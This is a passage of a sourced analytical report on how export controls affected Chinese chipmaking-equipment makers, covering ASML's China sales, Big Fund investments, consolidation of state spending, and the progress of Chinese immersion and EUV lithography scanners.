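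The rule also complicates the critics' premise that export controls reserve customers for Chinese toolmakers, because here the Chinese government reserves them, and it applies the rule to older kinds of equipment that foreign firms may still sell. The controls probably encouraged the rule, but Beijing had wanted to replace imports since at least 2006 and could keep the rule even if Washington lifted every control. Similarly, after the Trump administration approved exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American processors "unless absolutely necessary", as Shivakumar and colleagues report.

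### ASML's sales to China

ASML's sales in China roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. They should have fallen if the controls had simply shifted its Chinese customers to domestic firms.

| Year | ASML's machine sales to China | China's share of all its machine sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About €1.1 billion | 12% |
| 2020 | About €1.9 billion | 18% |
| 2021 | About €2.2 billion | 16% |
| 2022 | About €2.2 billion | 14% |
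| 2023 | About €6.4 billion | 29% |
| 2024 | About €8.9 billion | 41% |
| 2025 | About €8.1 billion | 33% |
| 2026 | About €6.4 billion, if ASML's forecast is right | About 20% |

These amounts are approximate because they multiply China's share by ASML's total machine sales. The shares for 2024 and 2025 come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*, and the totals for those years from ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. News reports often mix two measures. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) gives 36% for 2024, lower than the 41% used here, apparently because its figure includes income from servicing and upgrades. On that wider measure, ASML earned about €10.2 billion in China that year. The 33% for 2025 counts only machines, as TrendForce confirms from ASML's own presentation.

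The timing suggests that Chinese factories were buying ahead of the controls. China's share of ASML's sales was 8% in the first quarter of 2023, when the Dutch government announced its licensing rule, and 46% in the third, when the rule took effect. ASML also had a backlog of older Chinese orders to fill, so stockpiling cannot account for the whole jump. But foreign toolmakers across the industry saw stockpiling. In August 2024 an executive at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. A month earlier, the heads of ASML and ASM had spoken of customers digesting their purchases, and Allen infers from their remarks that many machines in China had yet to be installed.

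Chinese buying slowed later than ASML predicted. In July 2025 the company forecast that China would provide about a quarter of that year's sales, but the share was a third. China's share reached 42% in the third quarter, up from 27% in the second, according to Taipei Times (2025). At the time, Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, described "a very high cycle in China" and expected more normal business in 2026. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, predicted a significant decline in sales to China that year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025).

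The 2026 fall in ASML's sales to China looks steeper as a share than in euros because its other sales are growing fast. When ASML forecast a China share of about 20%, it expected total sales of €34–39 billion. It now expects €44–45 billion, so China would bring in about €9 billion if the 20% covers servicing as well as machines. China's share rose back to 23% in the third quarter, which 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) converts into €2.7 billion. That is probably too high, since ASML normally states regional shares for machines alone, and 23% of its machine sales is about €1.9 billion.

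Chinese demand was strongest for immersion DUV machines, where China accounted for about 70% of ASML's sales in 2024, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. These are the machines a Chinese rival would most plausibly replace first. So Chinese factories spent the first years of the Dutch controls buying as many foreign machines as they could get in the part of the market where protection would have helped Chinese toolmakers most.

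Allen suggests that the rush of imports may have temporarily slowed the growth of Chinese toolmakers, because factories spent their budgets on foreign machines while they still could. He acknowledges that his data cannot settle this. The slower growth could also be due to the loss of American parts and expertise.

### Etching and lithography compared

Chinese firms supply about 40% of the domestic market for etching and deposition tools, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. The Chinese toolmaker Naura reportedly provides 60% of the furnaces that SMIC uses to make 28-nanometre chips. In lithography the Chinese share is still very low. Either the controls or the difficulty of building lithography machines could explain the gap.

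Chinese toolmakers have gained most in equipment for older chips, which American and other foreign firms can mostly still sell to China. They have done worst where the controls are tightest. EUV has been off limits to China since 2019, and no Chinese EUV machine is on sale. If the controls explained Chinese firms' gains, we would expect the reverse. Bernstein's analysts, whose work Allen cites, similarly found that, across the whole chip industry, the complexity of a technology and its market predicted China's progress better than export controls did.

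But this comparison is biased, because governments choose to control the machines that China cannot make. Washington eased its control on etching machines in 2015, for instance, because Chinese firms already made comparable ones. Chinese firms will therefore always appear to be failing at making controlled equipment, whatever effect the controls have.

A better clue is which tools Chinese firms were furthest behind in before the main controls. CSET found serious weaknesses in almost every kind of Chinese chipmaking equipment, but singled out lithography and the machines that measure and inspect wafers. Lithography is still the hard case. Even the optimistic *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) puts lithography as the last gap to close.

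A modern scanner is hard to build because its optics, its light source and the stage that positions the wafer to within a few nanometres all have to work together. Besides Zeiss, ASML relied on a few thousand suppliers to develop its EUV systems, including Trumpf for laser power and Edwards for vacuum equipment. In 2023 The China Project found no comparable network in China and few engineers with lithography experience, and judged SMEE at least ten years behind. It also expected the controls to help Chinese toolmakers in older generations of chips without solving the problem of lithography, which is broadly what happened.

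Etching machines are also hard to build, but a factory uses many of them, for steps that vary widely in difficulty. A new toolmaker can start with an easy step, learn from it and move up. It has fewer chances to do this with scanners. Each scanner prints patterns that must line up with layers printed by other machines, so a poor one can spoil work that good ones have already done.

Most likely, technical difficulty determines which machines Chinese firms can make, while fear of the controls and Beijing's purchasing rules speed up the replacement of foreign versions of those machines. The rise from 10–15% of spending to 23% is large enough that demand from buyers worried about the controls probably played a real part, but it is weak evidence about scanners.

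### A ban in force and the fear of one

The Chinese market for EUV machines has been fully protected since 2019, but no Chinese firm has had a machine to sell. A toolmaker can't learn from its protected customers until it has a machine ready for factory trials. The ban could then matter a great deal, because the machine would not have to compete with ASML's.

Older immersion machines are a different case, because Chinese factories can still buy them under Dutch licence but fear that they soon may not be able to. This fear can help ASML by leading factories to buy more of its scanners now, as the sales figures show them doing. It can also help domestic suppliers if factories start training them as insurance, as YMTC did with other kinds of equipment.

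A factory can fill its production line with ASML scanners and still set one Chinese machine aside for trials. For an early-stage toolmaker, regular access to one good factory and its engineers may be more useful than a large number of orders. ASML's record sales are therefore limited evidence for defenders of the controls, because a Chinese scanner could be improving at an SMIC plant even as Chinese factories order billions of euros' worth of ASML machines. But a factory with ASML machines it hasn't yet installed has no urgent need for the Chinese one to succeed, and it can keep the trials small.

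It also matters which suppliers Chinese buyers see as risky. Allen reports that Chinese customers now require some foreign suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains. Reinsch and colleagues found that toolmakers from third countries benefit, and ASML was well placed to do so until the Dutch controls gave Chinese factories a reason to see it as a risk too.

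Chinese factories may also buy domestic scanners sooner, with or without new controls, if they have to wait for ASML's. ASML can build about 130 immersion machines in 2026. It plans to raise that by 30% in 2027 (ASML, 2026). Its management said in October that supply would still fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

The MATCH Act would ban sales of the older immersion machines to China, which Chinese factories so far only fear. A factory planning a new line would then have no foreign supplier, and the Chinese scanner now on trial at SMIC would gain the captive customers that Chinese EUV developers already have. Factories would not need that scanner, however, until they had put into use the spare ASML machines they bought between 2023 and 2025.

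## How much state money did the controls add?

China was spending heavily on its chip industry long before the United States restricted sales of lithography machines, so the size of Chinese budgets does not show how much the controls added. The controls could also have changed how well China coordinates its spending, or shifted money from chip factories to the companies that make their machines. There is reasonable evidence of a shift towards machine makers, though the known sums are small. The evidence that the controls increased total spending is weaker, and in 2026 Chinese chip executives were still complaining that nobody coordinated the spending.

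### State support before 2018

In 2006 the Chinese government adopted a long-term science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology, and it started "mega projects" to pursue it. According to *面向“十五五”的半导体装备的挑战与机遇* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), China at the time made almost no equipment for 300-millimetre wafers, the size modern factories use. A new Chinese production line got about half of its equipment from the United States and a fifth, mainly lithography machines, from Europe.

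Chinese toolmakers' sales rose from 1.7 billion yuan in 2008 to 85.3 billion in 2024, an average of about 28% a year. Ye and colleagues attribute much of this growth to state programmes, but Ye was chief engineer of one of them, so the claim calls for some caution. The 16-year average also doesn't show whether growth sped up after 2018.

China set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, in September 2014 to buy shares in chip companies. It started with 138.7 billion yuan, according to TrendForce. The 2015 roadmap came out almost four years before ASML's EUV licence for China lapsed. It set deadlines for Chinese immersion and EUV scanners, and called for half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips to be Chinese before 2020.

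Allen's CSIS study gives two examples of early support for toolmakers. The Big Fund invested in AMEC, which makes etching machines, in 2015, before the modern controls. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. That was before the American rule of October 2022, as Allen says, but after the ZTE affair, the end of EUV sales and the first American restrictions on SMIC, so it could just as well be part of China's response.

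### The reaction to ZTE

Allen reports that Xi Jinping and other leaders treated the American action against ZTE in April 2018 as a turning point and used it to justify an aggressive pursuit of self-reliance. In May 2018 Pony Ma, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said that China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. In the following years, the central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote semiconductors.

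Caixin Global (2025) also dates China's harder push for self-reliance to 2018. Even *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, a 2023 brief from DIIS, a Danish research institute that favours the controls, says China's serious effort to replace the wider chip supply chain began with Washington's moves against Huawei in 2019.

Wanting domestic machines more does not mean that Beijing paid much more for them.

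### Did the total grow?

Beijing has topped up the Big Fund twice, in 2019 and 2024, and each round was larger than the one before.

| Round | Planned size (billion yuan) | Size if it had only kept pace with China's economy since 2014 (billion yuan) | Known share for equipment makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 | 138.7 | About 1% |
| 2019 | 204.15 | About 210 | 7.7% of the first 36.6 billion invested |
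| 2024 | 344 | About 290 | No published breakdown |

The 2024 round was worth $47.5 billion, roughly as much as the first two combined. Fortune (2024) suggested that American pressure could be one motive for its size, along with recent successes by Chinese chipmakers. But China's economy, in current prices, was about 50% larger in 2019 than in 2014, and about twice as large in 2024 as in 2014. The 2019 round, the first after ZTE, did not keep pace with that growth. The 2024 round was about 54 billion yuan (some $7.5 billion) larger than it would have been if it had only kept pace with the economy since 2014.

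This is a crude yardstick. Without the controls, Beijing might have let the fund lapse after 2014, in which case the controls added all of the later money. Or it might have grown the fund faster than the economy anyway, since chips were already a priority.

The fund also had less to spend than the planned size of the 2024 round suggests. Bloomberg's *China’s $50 Billion Chip Fund Switches Tack to Fight US Curbs* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the fund, reports that a year after its launch the round had raised only part of the planned 344 billion yuan. These people expected the shortfall to be temporary, but said Beijing had become more cautious about betting on chips. The first two rounds had brought few breakthroughs, and in 2022 the government had opened corruption investigations into senior figures in the industry. The disappointing results therefore reduced state spending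 while the controls were increasing it.

Besides the Big Fund, Chinese companies receive tax breaks, free land, grants and money from local governments, and there is no reliable total. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an estimate of $150 billion in public funding for the whole chip effort since 2014. Allen writes that equipment firms alone have benefited from "hundreds of billions of dollars" in investments, tax credits and subsidies. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither source separates funding before the controls from funding after them.

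Allen's data show that research spending at eight listed toolmakers began growing rapidly in 2015. If the controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up again, but it slowed after 2021. Allen considers it plausible, though not proven, that the early controls made the government and chip factories more eager to support domestic toolmakers, which could still buy American parts and expertise. On this account, the toolmakers were already absorbing nearly as much money as they could use by 2022, and the new rules then cut off much of the foreign help.

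The Chinese equipment industry was already growing fast before the October 2022 rule, so the rule did not create it. The data are much less useful for judging the effect of American pressure since 2018, because they include only three years, 2015 to 2017, from before the ZTE case. The fast growth between 2018 and 2021 could have continued the earlier trend or been a response to the new threat.

A budget's percentage growth can also slow while its annual increase in money gets larger. If a firm's research budget goes from 10 to 15 to 21, growth falls from 50% to 40%, but the annual increase rises from 5 to 6. A company's research budget also isn't the same as state money, because toolmakers pay for research out of sales and share issues too, and about 18% of Naura's revenue comes from equipment for batteries and solar panels.

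The data leave out the companies that matter most for lithography. The scanner maker SMEE publishes no comparable figures, and neither do Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries. Allen thinks Huawei's investment could be an important gap in the data and points to a 2022 Huawei patent on EUV lithography. Until Washington began to cut it off in 2019, Huawei could have its best chips made abroad and had little reason to develop chipmaking machines. Its spending on them is therefore probably the clearest case of money that the controls added, though Allen describes it as private investment. The critics' argument changes little whether the money comes from Huawei or the finance ministry, so long as the controls brought it in.

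### From chip factories to machines

The Big Fund's 2014 round put 60–70% of its capital into chip manufacturing and only about 1% into equipment makers, according to industry data that TrendForce cites. That 1% is about 1.4 billion yuan, and a single advanced scanner can cost hundreds of millions.

The share for equipment then rose. By July 2021 the 2019 round had invested 36.6 billion yuan, of which 7.7% went to equipment makers, according to TrendForce's *An Overview of IC Design and Equipment Suppliers* (2021). If that share held for the whole round, equipment makers would have received nearly 16 billion yuan, about eleven times as much as from the 2014 round. Almost all of the increase would have come from the larger share, since 1% of the 2019 round would have been only 2 billion yuan. The timing is also consistent with the controls having raised the share, because this was the first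 round after the measures against ZTE and Huawei.

But the 7.7% reflects very few deals. It comes to about 2.8 billion yuan, and TrendForce put a single planned investment in AMEC at about 2.5 billion. The factories' share was 78.2%, higher than in the 2014 round, so the money for machines seems to have come from chip design and packaging. Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0* describes the 2019 round as focused on specialised products such as etching machines and testing equipment, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

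The AMEC case also shows why extra state money may not mean extra money overall. The US Defense Department had blacklisted AMEC in January 2021, which effectively cut off its foreign financing. Some of the Big Fund's investment therefore replaced foreign capital lost to the blacklisting.

The 2024 round marks a clearer change of policy. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) relays an analysis by the Chinese firm Jiwei, which found that the fund had turned from building factories to advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI chips, and had been most active in equipment and materials. Two of its equipment deals have known sizes. The fund put 450 million yuan into Piotech Jianke, which makes machines for bonding stacked chips. It also bought 800 million yuan (53.33%) of a 1.5-billion-yuan share issue by AMEC, according to 钛媒体's *中微公司：配募获大基金三期支持，战略收购杭州众硅圆满收官*.

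The fund still pays for factories, however. In October 2026 one of its sub-funds took 15% of the chipmaker Hua Hong's new plant in Wuxi, whose registered capital had just risen to $4.17 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). The stake is worth about $625 million, more than three times the AMEC and Piotech Jianke deals together. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reported that the Big Fund had reached that position in June. The fund has also backed a $362 million investment in Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots, according to DIGITIMES.

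Money for factories can still reach toolmakers, because a factory spends most of its budget on equipment and Beijing reportedly requires half of new equipment to be Chinese. If Hua Hong's plant spent $3 billion on machines (an invented figure) and met the requirement exactly, Chinese toolmakers would receive $1.5 billion in orders, about eight times what the fund paid for its stakes in AMEC and Piotech Jianke. The purchasing rule may therefore have moved more money to toolmakers than the Big Fund's change of strategy did, though little of it would go to scanners.

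### Money for lithography

There is no public figure for state spending on lithography. By July 2021 SMEE had received nothing from the Big Fund, though TrendForce expected it would. Bloomberg's sources said in June 2025 that the fund's 2024 round would concentrate on bottlenecks such as lithography and chip-design software. They named no sum, and it was unclear whether the managers had chosen any companies. In *China to pivot $50 billion chip fund to fighting U.S. squeeze*, Tom's Hardware listed SMEE among the possible recipients and said Huawei would probably not need the money. More than a year later, Jiwei's account of the fund's main investments included no lithography company.

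China's legislature approved the current five-year plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The Communist Party had set the plan's direction the previous October by making technological self-reliance a major national goal for the first time in at least a decade, the South China Morning Post reported. In EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in six fields, with integrated circuits listed first. It also promises faster development of key chipmaking equipment, materials and components.

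The plan's chip passages contain no funding figures. Reuters reporters Pan and Chen noted that the plan does not specifically mention lithography machines. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, sees the plan as confirming and accelerating a course China was already on.

Lithography may have received state money that published figures don't show. A secure laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, which would have needed funding. Beijing has more reason to keep its spending secret in lithography than in any other field, so even a large increase could be missing from the Big Fund's disclosed deals. The critics' premise could well be true of lithography, but the public evidence can't confirm it or show how much money was added.

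### Is the money better coordinated?

Shivakumar and colleagues credit the controls with shifting demand toward Chinese suppliers, rather than with increasing the budget. Beijing had aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached only about 30%, despite the $150 billion. The controls then gave reluctant buyers their own reason to choose Chinese suppliers, which brought customer demand into line with what Chinese firms planned to make. The controls, they argue, "may be achieving a goal" that decades of industrial policy had not.

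This conflicts less with Allen's study than it first appears, because Shivakumar and colleagues agree with Allen that Beijing's goals and subsidies came before the controls. Their argument supports the critics' claim about reserved customers more than the claim about state money, because they say money was already plentiful and customers were missing.

The two analyses disagree about whether progress sped up. Allen, writing in November 2024, saw fast growth before and after the controls. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote later and attribute the gains of 2025 to the controls. But a toolmaker may need many years to turn research money into a machine that factories will buy, so some of those gains could come from the subsidies of 2014 to 2019. Neither paper separates the two explanations.

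There is better evidence on whether the state's own spending became more orderly, and most of it suggests that it did not. In early 2026 the heads of Naura, YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean joined leading academics in a critical review of their industry, *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). It describes an industry weakened by small, scattered firms that compete to make the same things. The executives and academics also complain that the state has not done enough to turn its "national efforts" into practical action. TrendForce, citing the review, reports that China has more than 180 companies working on wafer-fabrication equipment. The executives want the government to pool money and people to build "China's ASML". Their own companies could gain from consolidation, but the complaint is still striking eight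 years after ZTE.

Ye and colleagues describe the same waste and blame the controls for part of it. They write that because the United States blocks Chinese firms from advanced chips, companies have expanded into products that other Chinese firms already make. Local governments and the profits from stock-market listings have drawn in more newcomers, who poach engineers from one another. In almost every type of equipment that China can make, more than five Chinese companies now compete.

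Beijing's order to local governments probably made this worse. Zhejiang province, for example, announced in January 2026 that it would develop chips and equipment at the 7- to 3-nanometre level within five years, following similar efforts in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Some of the extra local money may have paid several teams to solve the same problem. Such competition can produce a good etching machine, but it suits lithography less well because one company has to integrate the whole scanner.

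The government has begun to respond. Its five-year plan promises open competitions for key projects, subsidies paid only after results, and more support for the first use of new equipment, which could make factories more willing to try an unproven machine. The Big Fund supported a share issue that helped AMEC buy another Chinese equipment maker. Chip companies are also pooling their own money, and in June 2026 they launched a fund of 3.91 billion yuan (Cao 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*).

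In lithography, a new state-owned company, Aishengna, has brought together the teams of SMEE and Yuliangsheng, another Chinese scanner developer, according to an August 2026 report by Tom's Hardware. This is the first sign of the consolidation the executives asked for, about seven years after ASML's EUV licence lapsed.

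## Can money and guaranteed customers produce a rival machine?

Chinese firms have put immersion scanners into chip factories for testing, and a state laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine that produces light. As of early December 2026, no public report shows either kind of machine making chips for sale. The critics assume that a Chinese rival to ASML lacked customers and money rather than knowledge and time. That is partly true of immersion machines. In EUV, the shortages are of good optics and experience, which China has found hard to buy.

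### From prototype to product

News reports have used "breakthrough" and "mass production" for machines at very different points of development. It helps to separate four stages:

- A prototype does some of a scanner's work in its maker's laboratory.
- A delivered machine stands in a customer's factory, where engineers test it.
- A qualified machine has passed those tests, and the factory makes chips for sale with it.
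- A competitive machine is one that a factory free to buy from ASML would choose on cost.

| Project | Latest public information | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE's dry scanner for 90-nanometre chips | On sale, with little known about its use | Delivered, perhaps qualified |
| SMEE's immersion scanner | SMEE says customer testing is nearly over | Delivered, on SMEE's account |
| Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner | On trial at SMIC since September 2025 | Delivered |
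| Aishengna's immersion scanner | About five machines due in 2026 | Delivered, or close to it |
| Shenzhen EUV machine | Produces EUV light but no working chips | Prototype |
| EUV light source from the startup Langdao Silex | Over 15 watts | One component of a prototype |

A delivered machine must still keep up a steady number of wafers an hour, cause few defects, align each layer with the last and run for long periods without stopping, according to All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year*. In Liu's (2026) *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says it is very difficult to build immersion machines that run around the clock for a year and still make commercial sense.

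The chipmaker also has to learn to use the machine. Shim Dae-yong, a former vice president of the South Korean memory maker SK hynix, says in ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) that SK hynix needed two to three years to get meaningful yields after it adopted ASML's immersion scanners. SMIC has run immersion scanners for years, so it may need less time, but it also has to find the faults of a machine no factory has used before. If SMIC takes about two to three years, it would finish its trials between September 2027 and September 2028.

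### Chinese immersion scanners

Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup founded in 2022, built the machine that SMIC is testing. It reportedly supports 28-nanometre chips and, with multi-patterning, 7-nanometre ones (van Gerven, 2025, *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*). The Financial Times, which first reported the tests, compared the machine to the NXT:1950i, which ASML launched in 2008 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

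In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly twenty in 2027. ASML's shares fell more than 8% during that day and closed 5.8% lower. A day later Potkin (2026), a Reuters reporter, identified the company as Aishengna, the state-owned firm that had taken in the teams of Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The firm dates from August 2023 and has about $1 billion (7 billion yuan) in registered capital. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Potkin's source called the manufacturing mass production but said the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's.

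Later accounts differ on the number of machines. Potkin wrote on 28 July that SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were still waiting for theirs. Two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng had a target of twelve by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The twelve may include test machines that are not counted in the five. Nobody has published how many wafers an hour the machines process or how accurate their overlay is.

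None of these numbers is large. Twenty Chinese machines in 2027 would be less than a quarter of the number of immersion scanners that ASML shipped to China in 2024, and each would probably do less work than an ASML machine. Kim Hyung-jun, who heads a state-led chip programme in South Korea, points out in the ANI report that the Chinese design has only one stage, the moving table that holds the wafer. It therefore has to measure each wafer before exposing it, whereas ASML's two-stage machines measure one wafer while exposing another. If measuring takes about as long as exposing, twenty single-stage machines would do about as much work as ten two-stage machines.

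SMEE has made the boldest claims. In November 2026 it told visitors to a product showcase that its scanners for chip factories were entering volume production, with more than 90% of their key components made in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This claim could refer to its dry scanners. SMEE also said in 2026 that a customer was in the final stage of validating its 28-nanometre immersion scanner, according to a post on a Chinese financial website cited by TrendForce. But Tom's Hardware wrote in August that no factory had ever used the immersion scanner SMEE announced in 2023.

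A government contract gives a firmer idea of what SMEE can reliably build. In December 2025 SMEE won an order worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a dry scanner with a resolution of 110 nanometres and an overlay of 15 nanometres. Dutch law sets an overlay threshold of 1.50 nanometres for the best immersion machines.

SMIC might not announce that it had qualified a Chinese scanner, especially while the US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it has not done so. Better evidence is that SMIC is reportedly testing Yuliangsheng's machines on simpler chips than the AI processors they are meant for, and still relies on ASML for production.

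Forecasts for large-scale production range from about 2028 to the mid-2030s. In September, François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at UBS, compared Chinese lithography to ASML's around 2004, and mass production of immersion scanners may be two to five years away, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. In June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the news about Aishengna, which came a month later, as an embarrassment for the forecasters. Five machines on trial are not commercial scale, but if Aishengna delivers twenty in 2027, the mid-2030s forecast will look too late.

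A machine can be useful to China long before it is competitive. Shim expects yields of only 10–20% at first for advanced chips made with the Chinese scanner, while profitable production usually needs about 90%. Kim thinks the state can sustain the industry through this period by requiring electronics makers to buy domestic chips. On this point the critics are right about guaranteed customers and money, which pay for the years of low yields in which a factory and a toolmaker learn.

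### What Huawei added

In September the Financial Times described Huawei as the force behind the immersion effort. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the newspaper that Huawei plays "a project management role", because a prototype achieves nothing until thousands of suppliers and customers work together. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huawei invests in companies that supply lithography equipment, helps them get machines into factories such as SMIC's, and tests the Yuliangsheng scanner on its own production lines. Huawei has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier, the Shenzhen toolmaker that spun out Yuliangsheng.

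The records of SMEE and Yuliangsheng support the critics. SMEE had government backing for many years without getting an immersion scanner into commercial production, whereas Huawei had a strong reason to get one working once the controls had cut it off from foreign chip factories. Yuliangsheng went from its founding to trials at SMIC in about three years. That speed may have come partly from SMEE's support and partly from foreign parts, so it can't be credited entirely to customers and money.

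### Foreign parts in the Chinese machine

Yuliangsheng's scanner reportedly uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the newspaper's sources suggested the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market.

If Chinese firms took Zeiss lenses from older ASML machines, each scanner they built with one probably used up an older machine. China gains capacity this way only if the old machine was idle, broken or bought abroad. The supply of old machines is also limited, so a company can't plan to build twenty scanners a year from them. Nor is a scanner with a salvaged Zeiss lens evidence that a Chinese firm can make the lens.

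Other parts raise similar problems. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for the lasers that DUV scanners use as light sources. Beijing RSLaser, backed by Huawei's investment arm Habo, has supplied lasers for SMEE's older machines and reportedly for its immersion scanner. Many critical components still come from Japan, and supplier delays limited output in 2026 to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

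Aishengna's shortage of parts weighs against the critics' premise, because the company had a billion dollars in capital and three leading Chinese chipmakers were due to take its machines.

SMEE's figure of 90% domestic components depends on what the company counts, so it does not settle the question. A scanner has thousands of parts, and a firm that made nearly all of them in China could still need an imported lens to complete the machine. Huawei is also trying to close this gap. Habo and another Huawei-backed fund have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a maker of ultra-precise optics that split off in 2022 from Castech, a leading Chinese producer of optical crystals.

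### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed the Shenzhen project, citing unnamed people with knowledge of it. A team of former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's EUV machines. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team could not match the size of ASML's machine and made the prototype many times larger to get more power. When Reuters published the report that December, the prototype was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

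Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved, did not respond to Reuters at the time. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed at a media briefing in October 2026 that Chinese EUV machines were in development, but it gives no completion date. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) reports that Yu also acknowledged that China still relies on DUV and that EUV remains essential for advanced chips. No public report since December 2025 describes the Shenzhen machine printing a pattern on a wafer.

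ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came out 18 years later, in 2019. Working chips in 2030 would come only five years after China's own prototype, but they would not be an equivalent milestone if they came from a laboratory machine that was still a prototype. China would still have to make the machine dependable, which took ASML years.

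Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China's project is "technically feasible" and that only the timeline is in question. China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works. But Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Korean specialists doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

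China's immersion scanner and EUV machine are not ahead of schedule, though both might have come even later without the controls. The scanner reached trials at SMIC in September 2025, some months after the deadline in Beijing's 2015 roadmap, and the EUV machine will probably miss its 2030 deadline.

There is some direct evidence that the controls prompted China's EUV project. Reuters described it as the result of a six-year government effort, which puts the start in 2019, the year ASML's EUV licence lapsed. China also launched an aggressive drive that year to recruit chip experts working abroad. Two ASML employees said Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020, a year after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.

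### Source power and wafers per hour

In October 2026 a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, demonstrated an EUV light source with more than 15 watts of output. The company said that 90% of the components were domestic and that it needed three to five years to commercialise the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light sources in ASML's production machines produce roughly 600 watts.

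Power matters because the light-sensitive film on a wafer needs a fixed amount of energy to react. A weaker source takes longer to deliver it, so the machine processes fewer wafers. Roughly:

seconds per wafer = energy needed ÷ (source power × share of light that reaches the wafer) + handling time

The light bounces off about ten mirrors, counting the mask, on its way to the wafer, and even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of it. Ten bounces leave about 3%, and other losses might reduce that to 1%. Suppose also that the film needs 30 millijoules per square centimetre, or about 21 joules for a whole wafer, and that moving and aligning the wafer takes 12 seconds. These values are illustrative, but they give a plausible output for ASML's machines.

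| Source | Power | Exposure time | Total time per wafer | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, in production | 600 W | 3.5 s | 15.5 s | About 230 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, in the laboratory | 100 W | 21 s | 33 s | About 110 |
| Langdao Silex, prototype | 15 W | 140 s | 152 s | About 24 |

By this calculation, a scanner with Langdao Silex's source would process about a tenth as many wafers as ASML's. The real gap could be larger, because ASML states the power that reaches the scanner's optics, while Langdao Silex may have measured its 15 watts closer to the glowing tin, before some of the light is lost. A source also has to run for months without coating the mirrors in tin.

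Another Chinese group, led by Lin Nan, a former head of light source technology at ASML, is working on the efficiency of the light source. Its source turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% that a commercial machine needs, according to Tom's Hardware. It would need a laser about 1.6 times as powerful to produce as much light as a commercial machine.

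China could make up for a weak light source with money. Ten slow machines can do the work of one fast one if the state is willing to pay for all ten and the buildings to house them. The weak source is therefore the kind of shortcoming the critics have in mind, one that is very expensive but doesn't stop a determined government.

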